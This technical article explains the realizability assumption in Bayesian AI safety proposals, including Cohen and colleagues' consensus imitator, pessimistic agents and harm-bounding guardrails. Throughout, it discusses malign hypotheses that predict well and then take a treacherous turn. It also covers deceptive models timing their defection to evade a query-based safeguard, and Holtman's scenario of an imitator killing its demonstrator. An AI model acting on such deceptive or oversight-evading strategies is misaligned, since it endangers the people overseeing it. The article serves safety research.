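# The realizability assumption in Bayesian safety proposals: must the true hypothesis rank near the top, and can malign hypotheses outrank it?

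## Bayesian prediction, realizability and malign hypotheses

Realizability is the assumption that the process generating the data is one of the hypotheses the learner considers. Many guarantees for Bayesian learners depend on it. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a weight and updates the weights as data come in. If the true process is among the hypotheses, the learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

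In AI safety, the realizability assumption affects whether a system is safe as well as how accurately it predicts. Some researchers have proposed systems that act on their own only when their most probable hypotheses agree, and otherwise ask a human. In theory, such a system is safe as long as those top hypotheses include one that is true and harmless. Critics object that no hypothesis about a world as complicated as ours is right about everything, and that hypotheses that predict well for a while and then cause a catastrophe may carry more weight than the true one.

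### Prior and posterior weight

A hypothesis, or model, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next observation, based on everything observed so far. Suppose a machine shows either a green or a red light once a day, and a learner has three hypotheses about it. "Steady" gives green a probability of 90% every day. "Coin" gives green 50% every day. "Switcher" gives green 90% for the first ten days and 10% from the eleventh day on. Before seeing any light, the learner assigns prior weights of 20% to Steady, 50% to Coin and 30% to Switcher.

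The learner uses Bayes' rule to compute the posterior weights. It multiplies each prior weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, then divides by the sum of the products so that the weights again add up to one. After three green days the products are 0.20 × 0.9³ = 0.146 for Steady, 0.50 × 0.5³ = 0.063 for Coin and 0.30 × 0.9³ = 0.219 for Switcher. Dividing each by their sum, 0.427, gives the third column below.

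| Hypothesis | Prior weight | After 3 green days | After 10 green days | After 11 green days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20% | 34% | 40% | 85% |
| Coin | 50% | 15% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Switcher | 30% | 51% | 60% | 14% |

Coin started with the most weight but has almost none after ten days, because each day it assigned probability one half to a red light that never came. Steady and Switcher assigned identical probabilities on each of those days, so their weights are still in the prior ratio of two to three. Data cannot change the relative weight of hypotheses that assign it the same probability, so until the eleventh day only the prior determines which of the two ranks higher.

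### Predicting with every hypothesis or with one

Suppose Steady is true, so the probability of green on the eleventh day is 90%. That morning, the learner can turn its weights into a forecast in two common ways. The Bayes mixture averages the predictions of all hypotheses by posterior weight, which gives green a probability of 42%. MAP (maximum a posteriori) prediction uses only the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight, which is Switcher, and gives green 10%. Both forecasts are poor, but the mixture is closer because it also gives some weight to Steady.

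Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, bound the total expected error of each method over an unlimited run. The error at each step is the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over the possible next observations. Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis. For the mixture, the total is at most ln(1/w), a result due to Ray Solomonoff (1978). For plain MAP prediction, which Poland and Hutter call "static MDL", it is at most 21/w. If w is 20%, the bounds are 1.6 and 105. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, they are 69 and about 2.7 × 10³¹.

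The logarithm arises because the mixture includes the true hypothesis with weight w, so it gives any sequence of data at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. The true hypothesis can therefore give the whole sequence at most 1/w times the probability that the mixture does. Each sizeable error by the mixture accounts for part of that factor, and because these parts multiply, the total error is limited by the logarithm of 1/w.

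MAP has no such protection, because the learner may have to eliminate the truth's rivals one at a time. Weights add up to one, so if the truth has weight w, as many as 1/w hypotheses can start with at least that much weight. Poland and Hutter give a worst-case example with N hypotheses of equal weight. The true one predicts the symbol 1 forever, and each of the others switches permanently from predicting 1 to predicting 0 at a different step. They analyse a variant of MAP that picks the best hypothesis separately for each possible next symbol. It gives 0 and 1 equal probability for N − 1 steps, for a total error of (N − 1)/2. Plain MAP can do worse. If ties always go to the rival that is about to switch, it is completely wrong N − 1 times in a row. With N = 1,000, its total error is 1,998, while the mixture's total on the same data is about 1.3.

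This is a worst case, and Poland and Hutter point out that the MAP bound can be exponentially smaller when the hypotheses and weights meet certain regularity conditions. They also describe a class of simple coin-flip models in which the total error is just as large but spreads thinly over a very long time, which they consider tolerable in practice. In the case they call critical, the rivals are built like Switcher and the error stays large for about 1/w steps.

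MAP remains attractive because it saves computation by running one hypothesis instead of all of them. Poland and Hutter describe much of everyday machine learning, including training a neural network with a penalty against overfitting, as an approximation to MAP.

### The universal prior

Neither method specifies which hypotheses to include or how to weight them at the start. The most ambitious proposal for both is the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, introduced by Solomonoff in 1964. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that output predictions, and each extra bit of program length halves the weight. Poland and Hutter, in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, write the weight of a hypothesis as 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The error bounds then depend on this length. If the shortest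 program for the truth has 1,000 bits, the mixture's total error is at most 693, while the MAP bound has more than 300 digits.

With this list, realizability looks undemanding. The list includes every process that a computer could simulate, even random ones, so the true process is missing only if the world does something that no program can reproduce. Poland and Hutter call this "a very weak condition". However, no computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, so practical versions have to shorten the list. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, suggest keeping only programs that run in linear time. They also concede that the weights depend on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another, and that there are no clear criteria for choosing the language.

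### Malign hypotheses

A list of every program includes malign hypotheses, which predict well for a time and then give predictions that would lead to catastrophe if someone acted on them. The moment of this change is called the treacherous turn. A benign hypothesis gives predictions that are safe to act on, whether or not it is exactly true. Switcher follows the same pattern as a malign hypothesis. Its mistake about a light harms nobody, but the same mistake could kill people if an operator used the forecast to decide when to vent a boiler.

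The worry about malign hypotheses comes from work on mesa-optimizers, learned programs that themselves search for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the one their designers intended. Abram Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, applies "malign hypothesis" to anything that produces catastrophic output, whether or not it contains a mesa-optimizer in any formal sense. He also uses "treacherous turn" without requiring an intent to deceive. This broad usage is sensible here because a bad prediction does the same damage whether it comes from a plan or from an accident of the code.

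Intent does affect when errors occur, though, so a good record of accuracy offers little reassurance. Suppose a hypothesis is wrong once in a million steps, and a wrong prediction would be disastrous at 100 of those steps. If the error falls at random, it has a one in 10,000 chance of landing on one of the 100. If the hypothesis contains a planner that picks the moment, the error will almost certainly land on one of them. Both versions are right 99.9999% of the time, so they can't be distinguished by testing average accuracy.

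The malign hypothesis can even have a lower average error than an honest one. By Poland and Hutter's squared measure, a single total miss adds 2 to a hypothesis's total error. An honest but slightly unsure hypothesis, which gives 99% to the right outcome at every step, adds 0.0002 per step and so 200 over the million steps, a hundred times as much. Bayes' rule does penalise the miss, but only after the step on which someone may have acted. If a hypothesis gave the true outcome a probability of one in a thousand, its weight then falls by a factor of about a thousand relative to a rival that was nearly certain of that outcome.

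The error bounds have the same gap. Solomonoff's theorem implies that the expected number of steps at which the mixture is off by more than some margin ε is at most ln(1/w)/ε². With w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and a margin of ten percentage points, that allows about 6,900 bad steps, and the theorem doesn't restrict where in the run they fall. Demski concludes more generally that a prior can be close to optimal for prediction and still guide action poorly, because rare errors can be catastrophic when an adversary selects them. In his view, the standard tools of statistics deal with averages and long-run frequencies, while the difficulty here is with one-time events.

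### Three meanings of realizability

People who argue over whether realizability holds often mean different things by it. In the weakest sense, it requires only that the true model have positive prior weight, which is how Michael Cohen (2021) states it in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Poland and Hutter also assume this in their theorems, and warn that MAP prediction can fail dramatically without it.

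A stricter reading of realizability requires that the truth's prior weight w not be tiny. Every bound above depends on w, and a guarantee that allows 10³⁰ errors is useless in practice.

This difference came up in a 2021 exchange between the alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Evan Hubinger. Kosoy had proposed training a model on environments sampled from the prior. She argued that, given realizability, the real environment is one more sample from the same prior, so a deceptive model cannot tell training from deployment and cannot wait until deployment to deceive. Hubinger did not see why realizability mattered, since he took it to mean only that the true model has non-zero prior probability. That does not help if a deceptive model has a higher prior probability and fits the training data equally well, at least for a learner that ends up with the single most probable model. Kosoy answered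 that realizability does mean membership in the class in worst-case analysis, but that in a Bayesian setting it means that the bounds scale with the prior probability of the true environment. Hubinger accepted that on this definition the difficulty lies in the assumption itself, and said that he seriously questioned whether it applies in practice.

The lights example supports Hubinger's point about the single most probable model. Steady is on the list with a prior weight of 20%, yet Switcher outranks it for ten days and determines the MAP forecast on the day that matters.

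The safety proposals try to avoid this by consulting several hypotheses at once, in what Demski calls the consensus algorithm. At each step, the learner compares the predictions of its top set, the hypotheses with sufficiently high posterior weight. It acts on the shared prediction if they agree, and otherwise asks a human for the answer and updates its weights.

The scheme works because a single accurate and benign hypothesis in the top set can block any prediction it disagrees with. As Demski explains, malign hypotheses can then only match the benign one's prediction or disagree and force a question. This protection lasts only while the benign hypothesis is in the set, so the truth has to stay among the top-ranked hypotheses at every step for as long as the system runs. Demski calls this a strong form of realizability, and it requires more than including the truth among the hypotheses considered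 or giving it a decent prior weight.

How much more depends on the threshold for the top set, which Cohen and colleagues control with a parameter, alpha. A hypothesis belongs to the set if its posterior weight is at least alpha times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. After ten green days, an alpha of 0.1 admits both Switcher and Steady. They disagree about day eleven, so the learner asks. An alpha of 0.5 admits only Switcher, so there is no disagreement and the learner acts on the wrong forecast.

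Bad luck can have the same effect as a careless setting. Even when Steady is true, the first light has a one in ten chance of being red, which would cut Steady's weight from 20% to 7%. With an alpha of 0.1, Steady would then drop out of the top set after one day, while Switcher, at 10%, would stay in. An alpha of 0.01 would keep Steady in. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend setting alpha a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the truth, which designers have to estimate because nobody knows it in advance.

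## The case for the assumption: an imitator that acts only when its top hypotheses agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) turned the consensus algorithm into an imitation learner and proved five theorems about it. Cohen and colleagues published the final version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2022. An imitation learner, or imitator, observes a demonstrator, usually a human, and tries to choose actions with the same probabilities as the demonstrator.

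Most earlier theory of imitation assumes that the environment restarts. Cohen and colleagues compare a driving program that gets a new car after every crash with one that has only one car. They also give the example of a sales representative who writes to potential clients and cannot restart a relationship with any of them. With restarts, designers can train the program first and deploy it later. Without them, one early mistake can lead to situations that the demonstrator never faced, where the training data are of little use. Their imitator therefore never finishes training. It can hand a decision to the demonstrator at any step, and it is meant to do so less and less often.

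The theorems on asking the demonstrator and tracking her choices assume nothing about the environment, which may be random and change over time. The main assumption is that her policy, the rule that gives each action a probability based on the history so far, is on a countable list of policies that all have prior weight above zero. This requires much less than a complete model of the world, because the imitator only has to predict what the demonstrator would do next. Cohen adds in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that the imitator avoids the usual problem of having to model a world that contains it, because it can be bigger than the demonstrator. Whether any program matches a human exactly is a separate dispute.

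### One step of the algorithm

Suppose the demonstrator works at a help desk, where she either answers a message herself or escalates it to a specialist. The imitator has two models of her, and with alpha at 0.1, both have enough weight to be in the top set.

| | Posterior weight | Answer | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 80% | 20% |
| Model B | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Lower of the two | | 50% | 20% |

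The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it. Here it answers with probability 50% and escalates with probability 20%. With the remaining 30% probability, it asks the demonstrator to decide. If the two models agreed exactly, the minimums would add up to 100% and it would never ask. If each were certain of a different action, both minimums would be zero and it would always ask.

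The imitator updates its weights only when the demonstrator decides, because its own choices carry no information about her. If it asks and she answers the message, Bayes' rule raises model A from 70% to 79%. If she escalates, A falls to 48% and B becomes the most probable model.

Now suppose that A is the true model. The demonstrator alone would escalate 20% of the time. With the imitator running, escalation happens 26% of the time. The imitator chooses it in 20% of cases, and the demonstrator adds another 6% by escalating in a fifth of the 30% of cases she decides. That makes escalation 1.3 times as likely, or one plus the query probability. Cohen and colleagues show that this limit holds generally. As long as the true model is in the top set, the lowest probability that the top models assign to an action can't exceed its true probability, so no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely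 as under the demonstrator, where θ is the query probability at that step.

### Why the truth stays in the top set

Everything now depends on the true model remaining in the top set. Theorem 2 gives the probability of this. If the true model has prior weight w, it stays in the top set at every step, for as long as the system runs, with probability at least

1 − α/w.

The proof tracks the inverse of the true model's posterior weight. This number starts at 1/w and grows when the true model loses weight, but the first part of the proof shows that it doesn't rise on average.

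In the help desk example, the inverse weight of the true model A is 1/0.70 = 1.43. After a query, it falls to 1.27 if she answers and rises to 2.07 if she escalates. She has an 80% chance of answering and a 20% chance of escalating, so the expected new value is 0.8 × 1.27 + 0.2 × 2.07 = 1.43, the same as before the query.

The expected inverse of the truth's posterior weight never increases. Let p be the true probability of an action, and m the average probability that the models give it, weighted by their posterior weights. When the demonstrator takes the action, Bayes' rule multiplies the inverse weight of the truth by m/p. The expected factor is the sum of p × m/p, which is m, over the actions the demonstrator might take. Summed over all actions, m equals 1, and leaving out actions the demonstrator never takes can only lower the sum, so the expected factor is at most 1.

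The second part of the proof uses this to limit the chance that the weight ever falls as low as α. Suppose a gambler enters a casino with $10 and plays only games that are fair or favor the house. Her chance of ever holding $1,000 is at most 1%. If it were higher, she could leave as soon as she had $1,000 and would take home more than $10 on average. In the same way, the inverse weight starts at 1/w, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most (1/w)/(1/α), which is α/w.

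The threshold for the top set is α times the combined weight of a hypothesis and those ranked above it. That combined weight is never more than 1, so any hypothesis with a weight above α is in the top set.

The proof holds whatever the other hypotheses are like. A malign hypothesis can gain weight relative to the true one only when the demonstrator's choices happen to fit it better, and planning cannot make this happen more often. Hubinger proposed a scenario in which many deceptive models copy the true hypothesis perfectly until it drops out of the top set, then all defect together. However, perfect copying doesn't change the ratio of their weights to the true hypothesis's weight, so they gain nothing by waiting. Cohen replied that the true hypothesis never drops out if alpha is low enough, and that it would drop out quickly if alpha were too high.

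The proof requires the data to come from the model whose weight it tracks, because otherwise p doesn't cancel. Suppose the real demonstrator escalates 35% of the time, halfway between the two models. The expected inverse weight of model A after a query is then 0.65 × 1.27 + 0.35 × 2.07 = 1.55, which is higher than the 1.43 before the query. The theorem therefore no longer protects model A, and it doesn't cover the demonstrator's real policy either, because that policy isn't on the list.

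### What a "top 100" implies

Alpha also limits the top set to at most 1/α hypotheses. For example, the hypothesis ranked 101st has at most 1/101 of the combined weight of the first 101, because none of those above it weighs less, so it fails the test when alpha is 0.01. A rule of consulting the top 100 therefore corresponds roughly to an alpha of 0.01.

A top 100 gives only a weak guarantee. If the truth starts with a prior weight of 10%, the bound on the chance of losing it is 0.01/0.1, or 10%. If it starts with 1%, the bound is 100% and the theorem guarantees nothing. To bound this chance at 1%, alpha has to be a hundredth of the truth's prior weight.

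The researcher Koen Holtman worked through a case of this kind in the discussion of the announcement. The imitator has ten billion models of the demonstrator, all with equal prior weight, and all but one contain a planner with a goal of its own. The demonstrator keeps a hammer at hand and will smash the imitator if it misbehaves, so each planner predicts exactly what she expects until a moment when she is distracted and the imitator could kill her. With an alpha of one in 10,000, the top set has room for 10,000 models. All the models have the same weight until that moment and the algorithm breaks ties arbitrarily, so the true model has a one in a million chance of being included. If it is left out, the top models agree on killing her, and the imitator acts without asking her first.

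If alpha is below one in ten billion, all the models are in the top set. The true one assigns the killing a probability of zero, so the machine asks. Holtman concluded that in this range the approach solves the problem as he had set it up, provided the list is finite and includes the real policy. Cohen agreed with his reading and pointed out that queries become rare over time, but any treacherous turn still triggers one.

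### How often the imitator asks

An imitator that always asked would copy the demonstrator perfectly and be useless. Theorem 1 limits the asking. Let k be the number of available actions. The expected total of θ³, the cube of the query probability, over an unlimited run is at most

C = k × (24/w + 12)/α³.

Because this total is finite, the query probability must tend to zero, but the number of queries may still be infinite. If the query probability at step t were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would sum to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 200 questions on average in the first 10,000 steps and would never stop asking. The theorem implies that the expected number of queries in the first t steps is at most C^(1/3) × t^(2/3), a shrinking fraction of t.

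The α³ in the formula comes from Cohen and colleagues' proof. The proof extends Poland and Hutter's analysis of prediction with the single best hypothesis to a weighted average of the best n, which Cohen and colleagues call the "satis magnum a posteriori" estimate, Latin for "large enough". Its total squared error is at most 6/w + 3 for any n. If the average is accurate, each hypothesis with substantial weight in it must be accurate too. Each hypothesis in the top set has a weight of at least α, so its error can be up to about 1/α times that of the averages, and its squared error up to about 1/α² times. The top set has up to 1/α members, which adds the third factor of 1/α.

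If the imitator always saw what the demonstrator would have done, this argument would limit the squares of the query probabilities. But the imitator sees this only when it asks, so a disagreement at a given step produces evidence only with probability θ, the query probability at that step. Because of this extra factor of θ, the argument limits the cubes instead.

Theorem 1 holds whether or not the truth is still in the top set, so a falling number of queries is not evidence of safety. In Holtman's example, the demonstrator is dead and the surviving models pursue different goals. They disagree, so the machine asks her again and gets no response. Models that predicted a response lose weight, and eventually the machine does nothing and stops asking. Holtman describes this as the imitator converging on a demonstrator who always intended to get herself killed.

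### How closely events follow the demonstrator

The other three theorems apply to runs in which the truth stays in the top set. Theorem 3 concerns single decisions. In such a run, the imitator never overestimates the probability of any action, so its total shortfall across all actions equals the query probability. In the help desk example, it answers on its own with probability 50% instead of 80% and escalates with the correct 20%, so the shortfall of 30 points equals the probability of a query. As queries become rarer, the error shrinks too. The expected sum of the cubed shortfalls is at most C/(1 − α/w).

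Small errors in each decision can still add up to a very different course of events. Theorems 4 and 5 address this under an extra condition that Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which requires the environment and the demonstrator to respond to an action in the same way no matter who chose it. A client who treats a machine's letter differently from an identical letter by a human violates this condition. Cohen and colleagues argue that it is unclear what imitation would achieve then. A participant in the online discussion pointed out that the approach also gives no protection against a malign hypothesis that attacks through the physical side effects of running it on a computer, and Cohen agreed that this was worth noting.

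Theorem 4 compares whole histories of t steps. Its measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability that a history has with the imitator running and the probability that it has under the demonstrator alone. The bound is

C^(1/3) × t^(2/3)/(1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w).

This goes to zero when divided by t, so the average divergence per step does too. The total can keep growing, and Cohen confirmed in the discussion that no amount of data brings his bound on it down to zero. The direction of the comparison matters for safety because the divergence is large if the imitator often causes something the demonstrator almost never would, but not if it merely leaves out some of the things she would do.

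Theorem 5 is the main safety result. It takes any bad event that could happen within t steps and would have probability p if the demonstrator made every decision. With the imitator running, the probability that the event happens while the truth stays in the top set throughout is at most

t²C / [ln(t²C/(27p)) − 3 ln ln(1 + t^(2/3)C^(1/3)/(3p^(1/3)))]³.

This bound goes to zero as p does, but only as fast as a negative power of log(1/p). At each step, the imitator can raise the probability of a history by a factor of at most 1 + θ. If the query probability θ were 1% at each of 100 steps, a bad event could become at most 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as likely. If the demonstrator would never cause the event, its probability remains zero. The bound is much weaker than this example suggests because Theorem 1 limits queries only on average, and a rare bad event might occur in just those runs where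 the imitator queries far more than usual.

The theorem doesn't require any limit on how bad an event can be. Earlier results on imitation cap the possible loss, so a small rise in the probability of any event can do only limited harm. But if a demonstrator would never do something, there may be an extremely good reason for it. Cohen and colleagues argue that people keep the chance of devastating events well below 1%, so a rise from one in a billion to 1% is far more worrying than a rise from 1% to 2%.

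The bound is numerically very loose, though. With two actions, a true hypothesis with a prior weight of 10%, an alpha of 0.001 and a run of 1,000 steps, it falls below 100% only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability below about 10⁻³⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰. Cohen wrote that he and his co-authors expected much tighter bounds to be possible. When asked about limiting the probability of catastrophe to a small multiple of the demonstrator's own, he was 75% confident that the gap was a weakness of the proof technique and not of the algorithm.

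Even a perfect version of Theorem 5 would not cover the runs in which the truth drops out of the top set. Including those runs, the total risk of a bad event is at most the bound in Theorem 5 plus α/w. If α is a thousandth of w, then α/w is 0.1%, far more than the one in a billion chance that might be acceptable for a catastrophe. To reduce α/w to one in a billion, α must be a billionth of w.

### The travel agency experiment

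Cohen and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small simulated problem. The demonstrator works for a travel agency with three clients. At each step, at most one client needs a restaurant, and she answers four yes-or-no questions about it: whether it should have many vegetarian dishes, have a Michelin star, serve unfamiliar local specialties, and look good on Instagram. For each client and question, she answers yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A model of her is a list of these twelve probabilities, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible models. The algorithm's set of models includes all of them, and therefore the true one.

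A client leaves if some other set of probabilities explains the past recommendations more than 100 times as well as the client's real tastes do. A client who always wants a Michelin star will leave after a single recommendation of a restaurant without one, so some mistakes are irreversible.

With alpha set to 10⁻¹⁴ and equal prior weights, all 531,441 models start out in the top set. Only one combination of answers, yes to all four questions, has a nonzero probability under every model. Its lowest probability under any model is 1/81, so the imitator begins by asking almost every time.

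A snapshot of one run at step 1,000 shows how cautious this setting is. The second client always wants a Michelin star and a photogenic restaurant, and wants vegetarian dishes two-thirds of the time and local specialties one-third of the time. The demonstrator would request only the star and the photogenic restaurant with probability 22%. The imitator does so on its own with probability 11%, because the top set still includes a model with the wrong value for local specialties, even though that model has about one four-millionth of the true model's weight. The weights imply that the demonstrator had already decided 44 times for this client, and that the imitator would still ask her about 63% of the time.

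In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, each with a different random seed, the imitator asked an average of about 487 times per run, or on 1.5% of steps. No client left in any run.

Theorem 1 permits far more. With 16 possible combinations of answers, a prior weight of 1/531,441 and an alpha of 10⁻¹⁴, its bound C is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum of the cubed probabilities can't exceed the number of steps, so the theorem doesn't restrict a run of 32,768 steps. The imitator could ask at every step for longer than any machine could run and stay within the bound.

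A rough calculation explains why the real number is so much smaller. If the demonstrator says yes to a question one time in three, each "no" doubles the weight of the true value, 1/3, relative to the wrong value, 2/3, and each "yes" halves it. Because "no" comes up twice as often, this relative weight doubles on average once every three decisions. Pushing the wrong value's weight below an alpha of 10⁻¹⁴ takes 46.5 doublings, or about 140 decisions per client and 420 for all three. This is close to the 487 in the experiment. Dividing alpha by a thousand would add only about 30 decisions per client but would multiply the bound in Theorem 1 by a billion.

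The algorithm needs so few queries here because every wrong model is wrong all the time. None of the 531,441 models copies the demonstrator for a while and then departs from her, as a malign hypothesis would. Many models that err one at a time, at different steps, could force far more queries, and how many to expect in practice is in dispute. The researchers also knew the prior weight of the true model and could set alpha accordingly. By Theorem 2, the chance that the true model would drop out of the top hypotheses was at most about five in a billion per run. The experiment is good evidence that the algorithm can need far fewer queries than its bound allows against ordinary wrong models, but it did not test the algorithm against malign ones.

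### Going beyond the demonstrator

A pure imitator can't do much better than the person it copies. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) therefore uses the same algorithm to constrain reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns to maximise a reward. A common precaution in RL is KL regularisation, which penalises the system for departing from a base policy, usually an imitation of humans. The penalty is the KL divergence from the base policy, so it is large for actions that are unlikely under that policy.

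An ordinary Bayesian imitator makes a poor base policy for this purpose because it gives some probability to any action that even one of its models allows. Suppose one model of the demonstrator, with 70% of the weight, assigns an action probability zero, and another, with 30%, assigns it 10%. The imitator averages these and gives the action 3%. A system that always takes the action then incurs a penalty of ln(1/0.03) ≈ 3.5 at that step, which a large enough reward can outweigh. If the base policy instead uses the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns, the action has probability zero and the penalty is infinite.

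When the true model is in the top set, the minimum is never higher than the demonstrator's own probability. The penalty is therefore at least as strong as if the demonstrator herself were the base policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* states this as a guarantee for sufficiently small alpha, and summarizes the resulting rule as "Don't do anything I might never do". There may be no policy that stays close to such a strict base, so the system must also be allowed to refuse to act. The system needs the same realizability assumption as the imitator, but more depends on it because the system actively searches for high-reward actions.

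### What the guarantee requires

According to Cohen and colleagues, the two main weaknesses of their results are that they require a good choice of alpha and a list of models that includes the truth.

To set alpha, designers have to estimate the prior weight of the true model. The paper offers no general guidance on this estimate, because it depends entirely on the prior. If the estimate is too high, the true model may drop out of the top set. If it is too low, the imitator asks more questions than necessary. The following table shows how to keep the chance of losing the true model below 1% when there are two possible actions.

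| Prior weight of the truth | Alpha needed | Largest possible top set | C, the bound in Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| One in a million | 10⁻⁸ | 100 million | 5 × 10³¹ |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 8 × 10⁻³³ | 1.3 × 10³² | 10¹²⁸ |

Each time the prior weight falls by a factor of ten, the bound in the last column grows by a factor of about 10,000. The authors call this dependence on the fourth power of 1/w a weakness of their approach and don't know whether a better rate is possible.

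One proposed way to soften the assumption is for the imitator to begin with a long series of queries to the demonstrator, after which the designers treat the resulting posterior weights as the new prior. If models with half the total weight confidently predict the wrong action at some step, the demonstrator's answer nearly doubles the weight of the truth. A few dozen such steps would turn a tiny prior weight into a substantial one. The method fails if the wrong models almost never disagree with the truth during this phase, because each answer then removes at most a few of them.

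Cohen sees an advantage in having to guess only one quantity, the prior weight of the true model. In the announcement thread he compared his scheme with delegative reinforcement learning, a related method by Kosoy in which a learner can pass decisions to a human adviser. One version of her method assumes that the adviser never takes an unsafe action. Cohen's imitator works without an estimate of how likely the demonstrator is to fall into each of the world's traps, which may be countless.

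The authors concede that the realizability assumption is infeasible in many realistic contexts, because a computational model of a demonstrator will always differ from the real one in some way. They leave open the case in which the list of models contains only a close approximation. They think it is plausible that if the best approximation on the list gives certain bad events a low probability, the imitator will too, but they have not proved it.

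## The same assumption in schemes that predict harm in the wider world

Cohen and colleagues' imitator needs a true model of one person. An agent that pursues its own goal needs more, as does a filter that checks such an agent's actions, because both have to predict how those actions will affect the world. Their hypotheses are models of the world, and the proofs require the true one to be among them.

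### An agent that plans for the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a pessimistic reinforcement learner. At each step, it ranks its world models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of these models, then follows the plan for which this value is highest.

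Suppose the agent runs a greenhouse and can use the usual plant feed or a new one. It has three world models, which predict these rewards on a scale from 0 to 1:

| World model | Posterior weight | Usual feed | New feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 27% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C | 3% | 0.6 | 0 |

An ordinary agent would average the models, expect 0.82 from the new feed and use it. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers only A and B. The worst case for the new feed is 0.7, so the pessimistic agent uses it too. With β at 0.99, the agent must also consider C, which predicts that the new feed will kill the plants, so it stays with the usual feed.

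Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can hand decisions to a mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe. At each step it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their posterior weights, and calculates the reward that mentor would get in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the mentor decides. Suppose β is 0.99 and the agent draws world model A and a mentor who would use the new feed, which would bring 0.3 more than the agent's worst case. If the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, as in Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor decides with probability 15%. The mentor always decides when every plan has a worst case of zero.

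Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent asking the mentor tends to zero and that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They don't say how long either takes.

Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened, such as a chemical spill. A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause one, even if nobody has described the event to it. The proof relies on a false hypothesis that copies the true world exactly until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If this copy has prior weight v, the probability that an action chosen by the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

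(1 − β)/v.

Until the event happens, the copy and the true model make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. The true model probably keeps much of its weight for the same reason as in the imitator, and so the copy does too. If β is high enough, the copy is always among the models the agent considers, and every plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

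Like a malign hypothesis, the copy predicts perfectly for a time and then departs from the truth. But it makes this agent safer, because the agent plans for the worst. The proof uses the true model only to keep the copy's weight from falling too low. If the true model is not on the list, nothing ensures that the copy keeps enough weight.

Cohen and Hutter therefore assume that the true world is on a countable list of models, all with positive prior weight. They argue that this assumption is harmless if the list includes every world that a program could simulate. The copy has to be on the list too, so for this theorem they include all models that run within certain limits on time and memory. The theorem covers only events that a program can detect within similar limits. They also assume that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

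The required pessimism depends on how complicated the event is. With weights like those of the universal prior, if the event takes 20 bits to describe, the copy has about a millionth of the true model's weight. If the true model's prior weight is 1%, β must then be within one ten-billionth of 1 to keep the risk below 1%. For more complicated events β must be even higher, and no single value is high enough for all of them.

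The theorem also leaves a gap when the agent and the mentor take turns acting. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward of tails. Whatever the value of β, the agent learns to favor heads. An observer will eventually be 99% certain that the choices are biased, which would probably never happen if the mentor made all of them. With a high enough β, the mentor probably makes the choice that finally convinces the observer, by a fair toss, after the agent's choices have brought the observer close to certainty.

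### Bounding the probability of harm

Cohen and Hutter built caution into the agent itself. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues instead put it in a separate guardrail that can check any agent, in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024, presented at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence). The agent proposes an action, and the guardrail blocks it if the probability of harm could exceed a threshold. Harm can be any event that either happens or doesn't. Each hypothesis gives a probability of harm for each action and situation. The paper seeks an upper limit on the probability given by the true hypothesis, without knowing which hypothesis is true.

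They compare the problem to a committee whose members have different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates, the majority can outweigh the right member. If it uses the highest estimate, it can't understate the risk, because the right member's estimate is never above the maximum. The results concern which members are plausible enough to include.

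The simpler result applies when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's posterior weight by the probability of harm under that hypothesis. It then finds the hypothesis with the largest product and uses that hypothesis's probability of harm as the limit.

| | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: truth | 10% | 50% | 5% |
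| Early: rival | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Later: truth | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Later: rival | 30% | 20% | 6% |

The guardrail selects the rival in both cases. In the early case, it puts the risk at 10% when the true risk is 50%. In the later case, its limit of 20% is above the true risk of 5%. The limit is always valid once the true hypothesis has the most weight, because a hypothesis with less weight can only have a larger product if it gives a higher probability of harm.

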